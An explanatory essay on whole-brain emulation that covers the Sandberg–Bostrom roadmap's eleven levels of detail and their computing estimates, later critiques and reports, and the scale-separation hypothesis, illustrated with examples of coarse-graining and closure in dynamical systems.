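# Levels of emulation and the scale-separation hypothesis in whole-brain emulation

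## What is whole-brain emulation, and why must a level of detail be chosen?

Whole-brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is the proposal to copy the structure of a particular brain in detail and run the copy as a computer model, so that it behaves as the original would and for the same internal reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the idea into an engineering roadmap after a workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed how far the work had come.

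The roadmap has three stages: scanning, translation and simulation. In the first, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one under a microscope. Software then corrects distortions in the images, traces each cell from section to section, finds the connections between cells, estimates the properties of each part and stores the results in a database. In the last stage, a computer uses this database and equations for neural activity to simulate the brain over time, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

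The builders must decide how much detail to keep, and their choice affects all three stages. It determines the resolution of the microscope, the entries in the database and the variables in the equations. The model has to include everything the brain depends on, but with too much detail, no microscope can collect the data and no computer can run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore make finding the right level an early milestone, before emulating any whole animal.

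### What there is to copy

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. Each has a cell body, branching arms called dendrites that collect signals from other neurons, and a fibre called the axon that carries the neuron's own signal away (Kelly 2022, *Neurons and Glia*). The signal is electrical. Ions (charged atoms) cross the cell's membrane only through tunnel-like proteins called ion channels, and their movement changes the voltage across the membrane. In a resting mammalian neuron that voltage is around −70 millivolts. When incoming signals raise it to a threshold, more channels open automatically and an impulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon (Kelly 2022, *Firing Messages*). In most circuits the axon ends at a synapse, a junction with a gap too wide for the electrical signal to act directly on the next cell, so chemicals called neurotransmitters cross it instead.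 Microscopists confirmed the gap only in the 1950s (Kelly 2022, *Sending Information*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on the Dana Foundation's figures, roughly 150 trillion synapses.

A wiring diagram with a few numbers attached might not be enough to model a brain, because brains also contain neuromodulators and glia. Neuromodulators are substances such as dopamine and serotonin. They can alter a neuron's firing properties, the strength of its synapses and its capacity to learn, according to *Neurochemistry of Visual Attention*. Some can switch a silent neuron to steady firing or rhythmic bursts, which *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes as likely to alter the whole circuit around that neuron. Glia are cells that support neurons and are about as numerous as neurons in some regions of the human brain. One type, the astrocyte,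 regulates the concentration of ions around neurons and helps to regulate the formation of new connections. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs to include any of this, and in how much detail.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation, in the sense that both roadmaps use, matches what a system does from the outside. An emulation also reproduces the causes inside. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference into symbols in a footnote. A system has an internal state x at each moment t. An update rule f takes the present state and the inputs I and gives the next state, and an output rule g turns the state into something an observer can see:

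x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  
O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (The footnote's formula also requires the model's states to stay close to the original's even in a simulation, which is stricter than the authors' own wording. Zanichelli and colleagues define simulation by outputs alone.)

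For example, suppose a drinks machine releases a can for every third coin. Its state is the number of coins since the last can, f adds one for each coin and resets after a can, and g releases the can at three. A computer program that counts in binary, or with the letters A to D, emulates the machine, because relabelling the states doesn't change the rule. A program that replays yesterday's log of cans does not emulate it, because its outputs are right only if customers arrive at the same times as yesterday.

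Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point with a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the trace that stores it, or report that it has no such memory. More training on the same pages would not help the model, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

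Current projects fall on both sides of this line, and their names don't reliably show which. In November 2026 Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model that researchers plan to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners record activity through blood flow and magnetic fields and cannot resolve the wiring of individual neurons, so a model could predict those recordings very accurately and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

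A model with as many neurons as a human brain is not necessarily an emulation either. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes how a team at Fudan University in 2024 ran a model of all 86 billion neurons in the human brain on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed and simulated about five minutes of brain time. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons, so this one qualifies by neuron count. But the Fudan team had to extrapolate the connections from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the realistic number.

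The formula does not specify what x is. The answer is obvious for the drinks machine, but for a brain, x could be the average activity of each region, the voltage of every neuron or the position of every molecule. Each choice has its own f, and so its own standard for what counts as an emulation. A model might follow the rule for voltages perfectly and still fail to match the rule for molecules, because many arrangements of molecules share the same voltages and no one-to-one relabelling can connect the two descriptions. "Emulation" therefore always means emulation at some level of detail.

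Computer engineers rarely have to worry about which level of detail to emulate. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and the operations on them, and ignores the electronics underneath. This works because the makers designed the computer so that only the bits matter. Sandberg and Bostrom point out, however, that emulating an analogue video effect may require a detailed model of the circuits. Nobody designed the brain, so there is no specification in which to look up the right level of detail.

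Chaos makes the strict definition even harder to satisfy. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states soon diverge widely, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. A model built from an imperfect scan therefore could not track a brain indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the original could plausibly have behaved the same way. This seems right, because a living brain would not repeat itself exactly either. But testing an emulation then requires checking whether its behaviour falls within the original's range, which is harder to measure than an exact match.

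### What would count as success

The roadmap ranks its success criteria from an inventory of parts to a surviving person. It numbers these separately from its eleven levels of emulation, which rank emulations by detail rather than by success.

| Criterion | Name | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
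| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional, high-resolution scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A database that combines scan and parts list and maps the brain's low-level objects |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | A model with the full range of the species' behaviour and its full capacity to learn |
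| 5 | Individual brain emulation | A model whose activity resembles one particular brain more than any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | An emulation that can fill a social role, for example do a human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | An emulation with subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | An emulation that is a continuation of the original person |

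Criteria 1a, 1b and 2 are collections of data and, according to the roadmap, not yet emulations. The model has to run from criterion 3 onwards. Criterion 5 is demanding but testable, at least in animals. Researchers could train an animal, scan its brain and check whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Criterion 6a can also be tested, since people who knew the original person could try to tell the emulation's answers from that person's own. The roadmap has no comparable test for criterion 6b.

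Sandberg and Bostrom set aside criteria 6a, 6b and 6c, which they call poorly understood and hard to turn into measurements. They include them "for completeness" but confine their analysis to criteria 1 to 5. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. This was reasonable for technical documents, but it means that both groups judge whether a level of detail is enough for function and do not rank the levels by what experience requires.

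### The philosophical terms

Consciousness here means subjective experience. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) gave the usual definition, that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. He argued that no description of functional states captures subjective experience, because the same description could fit a robot that behaved like a person but felt nothing. He added that such a robot might be impossible, but that analysing the concept of experience would not be enough to show this.

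Three more terms come up whenever people argue about criterion 6b.

- *Supervenience.* One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) has the example of a forged painting that duplicates the original molecule for molecule, and so must have the same colours and shapes. If the mental supervenes on the physical, two physically identical brains cannot differ in experience.
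- *Multiple realizability.* This is the thesis that many different physical kinds can realise the same mental kind: pain, say, in a human brain, an octopus and a suitably programmed computer. The thesis is contested, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* makes plain.
- *Functionalism.* On this view, what makes a state a pain or a belief is the role it plays, meaning its causal relations to sensations, behaviour and other mental states, and not the material it consists of. The definition follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004).

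Sandberg and Bostrom use supervenience to set an upper bound on the detail anyone could need. Given some supervenience thesis, they suggest, a simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly meet some or all of the other criteria. Supervenience alone doesn't quite support this, because it covers a physical duplicate of the brain, and a computer running equations about particles is a very different physical object. The argument also needs multiple realizability, which they list as an assumption behind criterion 6b. Even together, these two assumptions don't establish how much detail a builder may leave out. Functionalism comes closer to an answer, since it implies that the builder should preserve causal roles, but one can describe causal roles at the level of brain regions, neurons or molecules.

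### What the roadmap assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom state their assumptions openly, following Nick Szabo's advice that designers of an untried technology should list whatever no laboratory has yet tested. They describe physicalism, the view that everything supervenes on the physical, as convenient but unnecessary. Six further assumptions carry the engineering:

- *Computability:* a Turing machine, the idealised digital computer of mathematics, can compute brain activity, or else the parts it cannot compute make no relevant difference to behaviour.
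- *Non-organicism:* builders need to understand the brain's components and how they interact, and can do without a total understanding of the brain.
- *Scale separation:* somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is at least one cut-off, a level at which a complete brain database (criterion 2) is sufficient for one or more of the later criteria.
- *Component tractability:* scientists can understand the components at the finest emulated level well enough to model them accurately.
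- *Simulation tractability:* a computer that people can actually build is able to run the model.
- *Brain-centredness:* accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, and not of the entire body.

Some of these assumptions are less strict than they look. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concedes that builders will need some functional understanding just to recognise which data are relevant, which conflicts with a strict reading of non-organicism. Other assumptions have become easier to assess since 2008. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors, which would still spend most of their time moving data.

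That estimate, however, holds only if the simplest neurons are good enough, and the whole list depends on scale separation, which is roughly the assumption that the brain's large, slow dynamics do not depend on the details of its small, fast ones. Both tractability assumptions concern the finest emulated level, so nobody can judge either without knowing which level that is. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off. They listed the question first among their uncertainties and expected trial and error to settle it, by comparing small emulations at several levels with the tissue they copy. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues described which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question.

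The phrase "one or more of the later criteria" allows for a level of detail that is sufficient for criteria 4 and 5, so that the emulation behaves, learns and remembers like the original, but insufficient for criterion 6b. Sandberg and Bostrom say only that it is "not obvious" how the criteria for social role, mind and identity relate to one another, or whether meeting criteria 4 and 5 would mean meeting those too.

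## Which levels of detail have the roadmaps proposed?

John Fiala introduced a scale of eleven levels of detail at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. A model at level 1, the coarsest, contains nothing recognisable as brain tissue, while one at level 11, the finest, includes quantum interactions between molecules.

### The eleven levels

The levels differ in how they represent a synapse. Level 1 has no synapses, because the model consists of large modules that process information, much as in early artificial intelligence programs. At level 2 the units are brain regions, connected by a wiring map that the whole species shares, and individual synapses are merged into the links between regions. Level 3 divides regions into populations of neurons but keeps only their average activity over time.

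At level 4, each neuron fires its own spikes, and a synapse is a connection whose strength changes with use. Models at this level usually use point neurons, which have no spatial extent. Level 5 adds the neuron's shape through a compartmental model, which divides the neuron into small segments, each with its own voltage, ion channels and ion concentrations. Each synapse lets current into one segment.

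The finer levels keep all of this and add chemistry. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites (the small molecules of the cell's chemistry), and level 7 adds protein concentrations and gene activity. Level 8 adds how protein chains join into complexes, such as the receptors at our synapse, and level 9 adds where in the cell those complexes sit. Level 10 follows every molecule individually.

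| Level | Entities in a human brain | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Computational module | 100–1,000? | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 Brain region connectivity | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ connections | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 Analog network population model | 10⁸ populations, 10¹³ connections | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 Spiking neural network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ in print, 10¹⁹ recomputed |
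| 5 Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 Metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 Proteome | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 Distribution of complexes | 10²¹ states and locations | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
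| 11 Quantum | about 10²⁶ atoms, or fewer molecules that carry quantum states | no estimate | no estimate |

The last column is the product of three numbers: how many things the computer has to update, how many operations each update takes, and how many updates there are in a second of brain time. At level 5 there are 10¹⁵ compartments, or about one for every synapse. Each takes 10³ operations per step, with 10⁴ steps in a second, so the total is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second. (The roadmap labels the 10³ as a rate per millisecond, which would give 10²¹. The printed total only works if it is a rate per step.)

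The same multiplication reproduces every other printed total except level 4's. For level 4, multiplying 10¹⁵ connections by 10 operations each and 10³ steps per second gives 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten times the printed figure. Counting neurons instead of connections would give 10¹⁵, so that doesn't explain the difference. The rows are also not quite comparable. Level 5 counts compartments, while levels 6 to 9 count every variable in every compartment, and the number of compartments rises tenfold between levels 5 and 6 without explanation.

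Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable", and the one for level 5 depends heavily on the modeller's choices. Zanichelli and colleagues note that two to five compartments per neuron may often be enough to capture how the cell body and dendrites interact. Five compartments in each of 10¹¹ neurons would need 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, two thousand times fewer than the table lists, although the synapses would add to that. The computing requirements of two level 5 models can therefore differ about as much as those of levels 4 and 5 do in the table.

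### Understanding against data

A coarser model needs less computing but more understanding. At level 10, physicists understand the basic mechanics well, and the builder mainly has to collect an enormous number of simple facts about what each molecule is and where it is. At level 1 there may be only a few hundred modules, but the builder has to work out what each one computes, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect the functions of brain areas to be "exceedingly multifaceted". Level 5 lies between these extremes because the biophysics of membranes is complex, but researchers can study it one cell at a time.

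Finer levels also need higher-resolution imaging. The thinnest axons, and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit, can be 50 nanometres across or less, so imaging has to resolve details of around 5 nanometres just to trace the wiring. At level 11, scanning might be a bigger obstacle than computing, because quantum mechanics limits what any scan can measure.

### What the workshop expected

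Workshop participants took an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus was levels 4 to 6, with a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that some elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first, but that a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The roadmap thanks thirteen participants by name, so four dissenters would have been a large minority. Nobody had run an experiment that could settle the disagreement, so the poll is best read as a record of informed opinion in 2007.

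Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and random synaptic transmission contribute to computation. Other participants put the minimum for individuality at level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on levels 4 to 6 and left open whether finer levels would be needed. They expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because builders can safely leave something out only once they know it doesn't matter.

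Some possible requirements don't fit on the scale. Glia, for instance, are extra cells that a model could include at almost any level of detail. The roadmap therefore lists thirteen complications in a separate table, with informal judgements of how likely each is to be necessary and how hard it would be to implement.

| Judged likelihood | Complications, with the difficulty of including them |
|---|---|
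| Very likely | Synaptic adaptation (minor); undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators (minor); undiscovered ion channels (minor) |
| Likely | Spinal cord (minor) |
| Somewhat likely | Volume transmission, in which signalling molecules diffuse through the fluid between cells (medium); the body's chemical environment (medium); new neurons and remodelled connections (medium) |
| Possible | Glia (minor); ephaptic effects, in which a neuron's electric current influences its neighbours without a synapse (medium) |
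| Very unlikely | Dynamical state, the ongoing activity that a scan of a dead brain misses (profound); quantum computation (profound); analogue computation (profound); true randomness (medium to profound) |

Some of these would add little to the computing requirements. Synaptic adaptation, the temporary weakening or strengthening of a synapse after repeated use, adds one to three variables per synapse. Including glia could increase storage at least tenfold, but their calcium signals take seconds, so the computer could update them far less often than neurons. Simulating ephaptic effects would need only about 10 terabytes of memory, but as much processing as a compartmental model of every neuron and glial cell.

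The roadmap rates every "profound" problem as very unlikely, which is a little convenient. These ratings may be correct (physics counts heavily against quantum computation in warm tissue, for example), but the table doesn't explain how the likelihoods were reached. The table also rates unknown neuromodulators as a "minor" problem because they should resemble the known ones, yet the accompanying text calls quantitative models of neuromodulation "a sizeable challenge". Presumably "minor" refers to the difficulty of programming them, and the laboratory work would still be considerable.

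### What computers can run now

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough processing power for each level. If supercomputers kept improving at the pace of 2008, level 4 would be affordable in 2019 and level 5 in 2033. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the dates were 2042 and 2068. The earliest date for level 10 was 2111.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, and the 2019 one was too optimistic. The Fudan team's processors cost far more than a million dollars in 2024, and their human-scale model still ran much slower than a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, that a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The processing figure agrees with the recomputed one for level 4. Memory is the harder requirement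 to meet. The largest graphics processor they mention in their preprint holds 288 gigabytes, so just storing the model would take roughly 3,500 to 10,400 of them, which would then have to exchange spikes fast enough to keep up with one another.

Emulating a smaller brain takes much less computing power. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a modern laptop can comfortably run an insect-sized brain, while a mouse brain needs a cluster of graphics processors. The estimates for the mouse are still rough. The preprint gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the web edition gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵, which is at least fifty times more.

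Modellers have also begun to run large models near level 5. Dueweke describes one at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. It includes the branches of mouse neurons, the activation of their synapses and the voltages across their membranes. The team now wants to move from single brain areas to the entire mouse brain. Level 10 remains infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best. They consider it unrealistic to simulate even a single neuron at that level for any useful length of time.

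In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains in three to eight years. A human emulation is probably a few decades away and would need roughly an entire data centre. Even with more computing power, researchers would still have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and molecules. The 2008 roadmap named computing power and money for scanning as the most likely limits on large emulations. The 2025 report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

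### Koene's objection

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, had made a related complaint in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said that the 2008 document was not really a roadmap, and that those involved largely agreed. He argued that it dealt almost entirely with how to acquire the brain's structure and neglected system identification, which means working out from data what an unknown component does.

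Koene's model case is the work of Ted Berger, who was developing a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The researcher treats a piece of tissue as a black box, records the signals that go in and come out, and fits a formula that predicts one from the other. Berger used a Volterra expansion, which in its simplest form looks like this:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σ Σ k₂(a,b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

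Here x is the input, y is the output, and a and b are delays. The weights k₁ describe how much an input still matters after a delay a. The weights k₂ describe the joint effect of pairs of inputs, since two spikes in quick succession may have more or less effect than the sum of two separate ones. The researcher estimates all the weights from recordings, and the formula doesn't describe what is inside the box.

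By the definitions above, such a formula only simulates the contents of its box. A model of many such boxes could still emulate the signals that pass between them, so drawing the boxes means choosing a level of emulation. The modeller also has to decide which signals matter. Koene compares this to a computer chip, where the voltages that stand for 0 and 1 matter but the heat a component gives off does not. He therefore thinks one can't sensibly discuss levels of detail before saying what a satisfactory emulation has to do.

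He guessed ("strictly a hunch") that an emulation would mix levels. Researchers would collect most data at one level and go into finer detail in some places, for example to distinguish types of synaptic receptor. He thought it less likely that anyone would need to map every protein in a brain, although laboratories would have to study proteins thoroughly in representative samples. He agreed with nearly all of the roadmap's judgements about complications.

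The objection is slightly unfair, because the roadmap lists inferring function from scans among its main uncertainties and makes demonstrating it a milestone. Sandberg and Bostrom also described their document as a first draft. But the roadmap doesn't explain how to make the inference, and Koene has turned out to be largely right on this point. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. They add that recordings of undisturbed activity often can't determine a model's parameters, since different settings may produce similar outputs. They want experiments that stimulate chosen neurons and measure the response. Carboncopies, the foundation that Koene started, now generates artificial brains whose properties are known exactly, so that researchers can test whether their methods recover those properties.

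### Seven scales instead of one

Koene's mixture of levels is hard to place on a single scale where every kind of detail increases together. The Fudan model is also hard to place, because it has roughly the right number of spiking neurons, which suggests level 4, but its wiring is mostly guesswork. Zanichelli and colleagues instead rate a model's biological detail on seven separate dimensions. They also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs to count as an emulation. The last column below follows the wording of the web edition.

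| Dimension | Least detailed | Most detailed | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | Small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all neurons in the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Several types |
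| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | No minimum |
| Neuron model | Units that do not spike | Compartments | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | No minimum |
| Time resolution | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough for spikes |

On the 2008 scale, a minimal brain emulation is roughly a level 4 model with accurate wiring. The definition sets no minimum for plasticity, so a model that can't learn could qualify as an emulation and still fail the roadmap's criterion 4, which requires the species' full capacity to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues make clear that meeting their minimum doesn't show whether a model is accurate. Schons sets a stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, with compartmental neurons, full plasticity, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual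 body. He presents this as a working definition, since no official one exists, and doesn't claim to know that every item is necessary. The seven scales make it easier to describe what a model contains, but where a faithful emulation has to fall on each one is the question that the 2025 report calls central and unresolved.

Even the simplest of the seven has changed between versions. The web edition raises the threshold for a "whole brain" model from 90 per cent of the neurons to 95 per cent, across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. *Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026) dates the web edition to 2026, so 95 per cent is the more recent threshold.

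Some current work is deliberately much coarser than any of this. The digital twin that Stanford announced in November 2026 will rely on two kinds of whole-brain imaging. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *The Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes one as having millimetre resolution and the other millisecond resolution. A human brain has a volume of 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, so a model with one unit per cubic millimetre would fall between the 10⁵ regions of level 2 and the 10⁸ populations of level 3.

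The Stanford team's "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model fitted to both kinds of recording and to people's behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, perhaps rivalling electrodes inside the brain. This seems optimistic for single neurons. One cubic millimetre of a functional MRI scan averages over tens of thousands of them, and a great many firing patterns would produce the same average. The model could predict new scans accurately and still have the wrong firing pattern, so the team would have to check that pattern against recordings from inside the brain.

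## What is scale separation, and when does a system have it?

Sandberg and Bostrom state the scale-separation hypothesis in two slightly different ways. The version in their list of assumptions is easy to satisfy because it requires only "one or more" of the later success criteria, so a model that merely slept and woke like a brain (criterion 3) would count. Their main discussion uses a stricter version, in which a parts list and a complete scan at the cut-off (criteria 1a and 1b) make the later criteria achievable.

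In both versions, the large, slow dynamics are "not functionally sensitive to the dynamics of the smaller/faster scale". If one level is sufficient, finer levels should be too, so the level worth finding is the coarsest one that still reproduces the brain's function and behaviour. This is the cut-off level. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest four places where a cut-off might lie, here from coarse to fine:

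- *The minicolumn*, a narrow vertical group of neurons in the cortex. Builders could then ignore individual neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this less likely than the others.
- *The synapse.* A simple rule for signals and connection strengths would replace the chemistry.
- *Concentrations.* The model would keep the amount of each substance and drop the individual molecules.
- *The atom.* They think this would probably work, but it would need enormous computing power.

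### Lasers, logic gates and turbulence

Their first example of scale separation is the laser. Countless atoms inside it exchange energy with light, but an accurate model can leave out the atoms and include only the growth and decay of a few patterns of light, called modes. This works in many lasers because the atoms settle much faster than the light builds up, so the strength of the light at any moment determines the atoms' average behavior.

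The second example is the logic gate, where electrical detail can be ignored for a different reason. A gate treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and it outputs a voltage near the middle of the right range, so small errors disappear at every step instead of adding up.

Turbulence is their example of a system without scale separation, and they write that "macroscale predictions become impossible without simulating the entire microscale". They are right that turbulence has no gap between its scales. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up again, until the eddies are so small that friction within the fluid stops them. But engineers routinely predict turbulent flows without simulating the smallest eddies. In a method called large-eddy simulation, the computer follows only the eddies above a chosen size and uses a formula for the effect of the rest. The best-known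 formula, which the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky published in 1963, treats the small eddies as extra friction:

ν = (CΔ)² |S|

Here ν is the extra viscosity, Δ is the size below which the simulation does not track eddies, |S| measures how strongly the large-scale flow stretches and shears the fluid, and C is a constant, usually between 0.1 and 0.2. The right-hand side contains no information about individual small eddies.

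The method predicts averages well, such as the drag on a car, but is much worse at predicting where a particular eddy will be in a minute. It also struggles close to walls, where the important eddies are themselves small. Turbulence therefore doesn't support the claim that a system needs a gap between its scales to be modelled coarsely, but it does show that whether a coarse model works depends on what one wants to predict.

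### Separation by speed

The laser suggests a general method, which is to let the fast parts of a system settle and then write an equation for the slow parts alone. Two equations are enough to show when this works:

dx/dt = −x + y  
ε dy/dt = x/2 − y

The number ε sets the speed of y. If ε is tiny, y changes very quickly until it reaches x/2, where its rate of change is zero. The shortcut is to assume that y always equals x/2. Substituting this into the first equation gives dx/dt = −x/2, so x decays at a rate of 0.5 and the model no longer needs y.

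To check the shortcut, suppose that both variables shrink in proportion to e^(−rt), where r is the true decay rate. Substituting this into the two equations gives εr² − (1 + ε)r + 1/2 = 0. The smaller solution is the slow rate:

r = [1 + ε − √(1 + ε²)] / 2ε

| ε | True slow rate | Error of the shortcut's 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.49975 | 0.05 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 5 per cent |
| 1 | 0.293 | 71 per cent |

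When ε = 1, the two variables change at about the same speed, and the shortcut fails badly. If x starts at 1 and y at 0.5, the true value of x after ten units of time is about 0.046, but the shortcut gives 0.007.

Even when the shortcut works, the model still has to include y's effect on x. If it left y out, x would decay at a rate of 1, twice the correct rate. The builder can ignore where y started and exactly how fast it moves, but still has to know that it settles at half of x. Neuroscientists take the same shortcut when they assume that a fast ion channel responds instantly to the voltage, and they still have to measure how strongly it responds.

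For the shortcut to work, y must settle as well as be fast. Suppose the second equation were ε dy/dt = x/2 + y. Then y would have a resting point at −x/2, but any deviation from it would grow. With ε = 0.001, both variables would grow exponentially from almost any starting point, at a rate of about 1,000, whereas the shortcut predicts that x decays smoothly at a rate of 1.5.

### Closure

A more general property than a difference in speed is closure. A coarse description is closed if its own present state predicts its future as well as the detailed state would. One way to test this is to compare two routes. The first lets the detailed system run for a while and then coarse-grains the result. The second coarse-grains at the start and lets the coarse model run for the same time. If the description is closed, both routes end in the same place. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*,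 write this for a system without randomness as

f(ξ(x, t)) = η(f(x), t)

where x is the detailed state, f is the rule that coarse-grains it, ξ moves the detailed state forward by a time t, and η does the same for the coarse state.

In a random system, the two routes have to give the same probabilities. The simplest case is a Markov chain, a system whose chance of moving to each state depends only on its present state. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) take a chain with the states a, b and c, and merge a and b into one coarse state, A. They show that the merged chain is closed if a and b have the same chance of leading to c. Mathematicians then call the original chain lumpable. The two chains below differ only in what happens after b.

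| Present state | Chance of a next | Chance of b next | Chance of c next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b, first chain | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| b, second chain | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first chain is lumpable. If it starts in a, the chance of being in A after one step is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and if it starts in b, it is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. A coarse model with the single rule "from A, stay with probability 0.8" is therefore exactly right, even though a and b have different transition probabilities.

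The second chain moves to c with probability 0.2 from a and 0.6 from b. Both a and b look like A, so no single probability of moving from A to c is right for both. But somebody who recorded only A and c might never notice. Once the chain has run for a long time, a and b are equally likely whenever the system is in A, whatever happened before. The chance of c is then 0.4 at every step, and the record looks like tosses of a biased coin.

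Most ways of coarse-graining a system are not closed. Rosas and colleagues call lumpability the exception, and Barnett and Seth expect that almost no arbitrary way of merging states will be closed. Rosas and colleagues do give some examples of closure, including a model of gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, the chance of losing one is qz/n and the chance of gaining one is q(n − z)/n. These chances depend on how many molecules are in each chamber, but not on which ones.

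Another example, closer to the brain, is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron is either on or off and the synapses store a few patterns of activity. Its designer sets the strength of each synapse by counting the stored patterns in which its two neurons agree and subtracting those in which they disagree. The input to every neuron then depends only on how closely the current activity resembles each stored pattern, so a network of a thousand neurons with five memories has a closed description with five numbers.

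This is encouraging for the hope of a cut-off coarser than the neuron, but it depends on the special rule for the synapses, and the synapses in a real brain were not set by such a rule. Adding one strong connection between two particular neurons would generally break the closure, because the second neuron's input would then depend on the first one's activity.

### What the formal theories add

Living tissue is unlikely to satisfy closure exactly, so it is useful to measure how far a description falls short. Barnett and Seth call a coarse process dynamically independent if the history of the detailed system doesn't improve predictions based on the coarse process's own history. When it does improve them, they measure the improvement in bits as transfer entropy. In the second chain, uncertainty about the next coarse state is 0.971 bits given only the coarse history and 0.896 bits on average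 given the detailed state. The difference, 0.075 bits per step, is the predictive information lost by merging a and b. For the first chain, the difference is zero.

A description can score zero and still be useless for emulation. Barnett and Seth give the example of a galaxy, whose average position and total momentum are perfectly predictable without any information about individual stars. The total momentum of an isolated brain is just as predictable, but knowing it doesn't help to emulate the brain. Pure noise can also score zero, if nothing in the system's past helps to predict it. An emulator needs a description that is closed, or nearly so, and that contains the variables that matter for behaviour.

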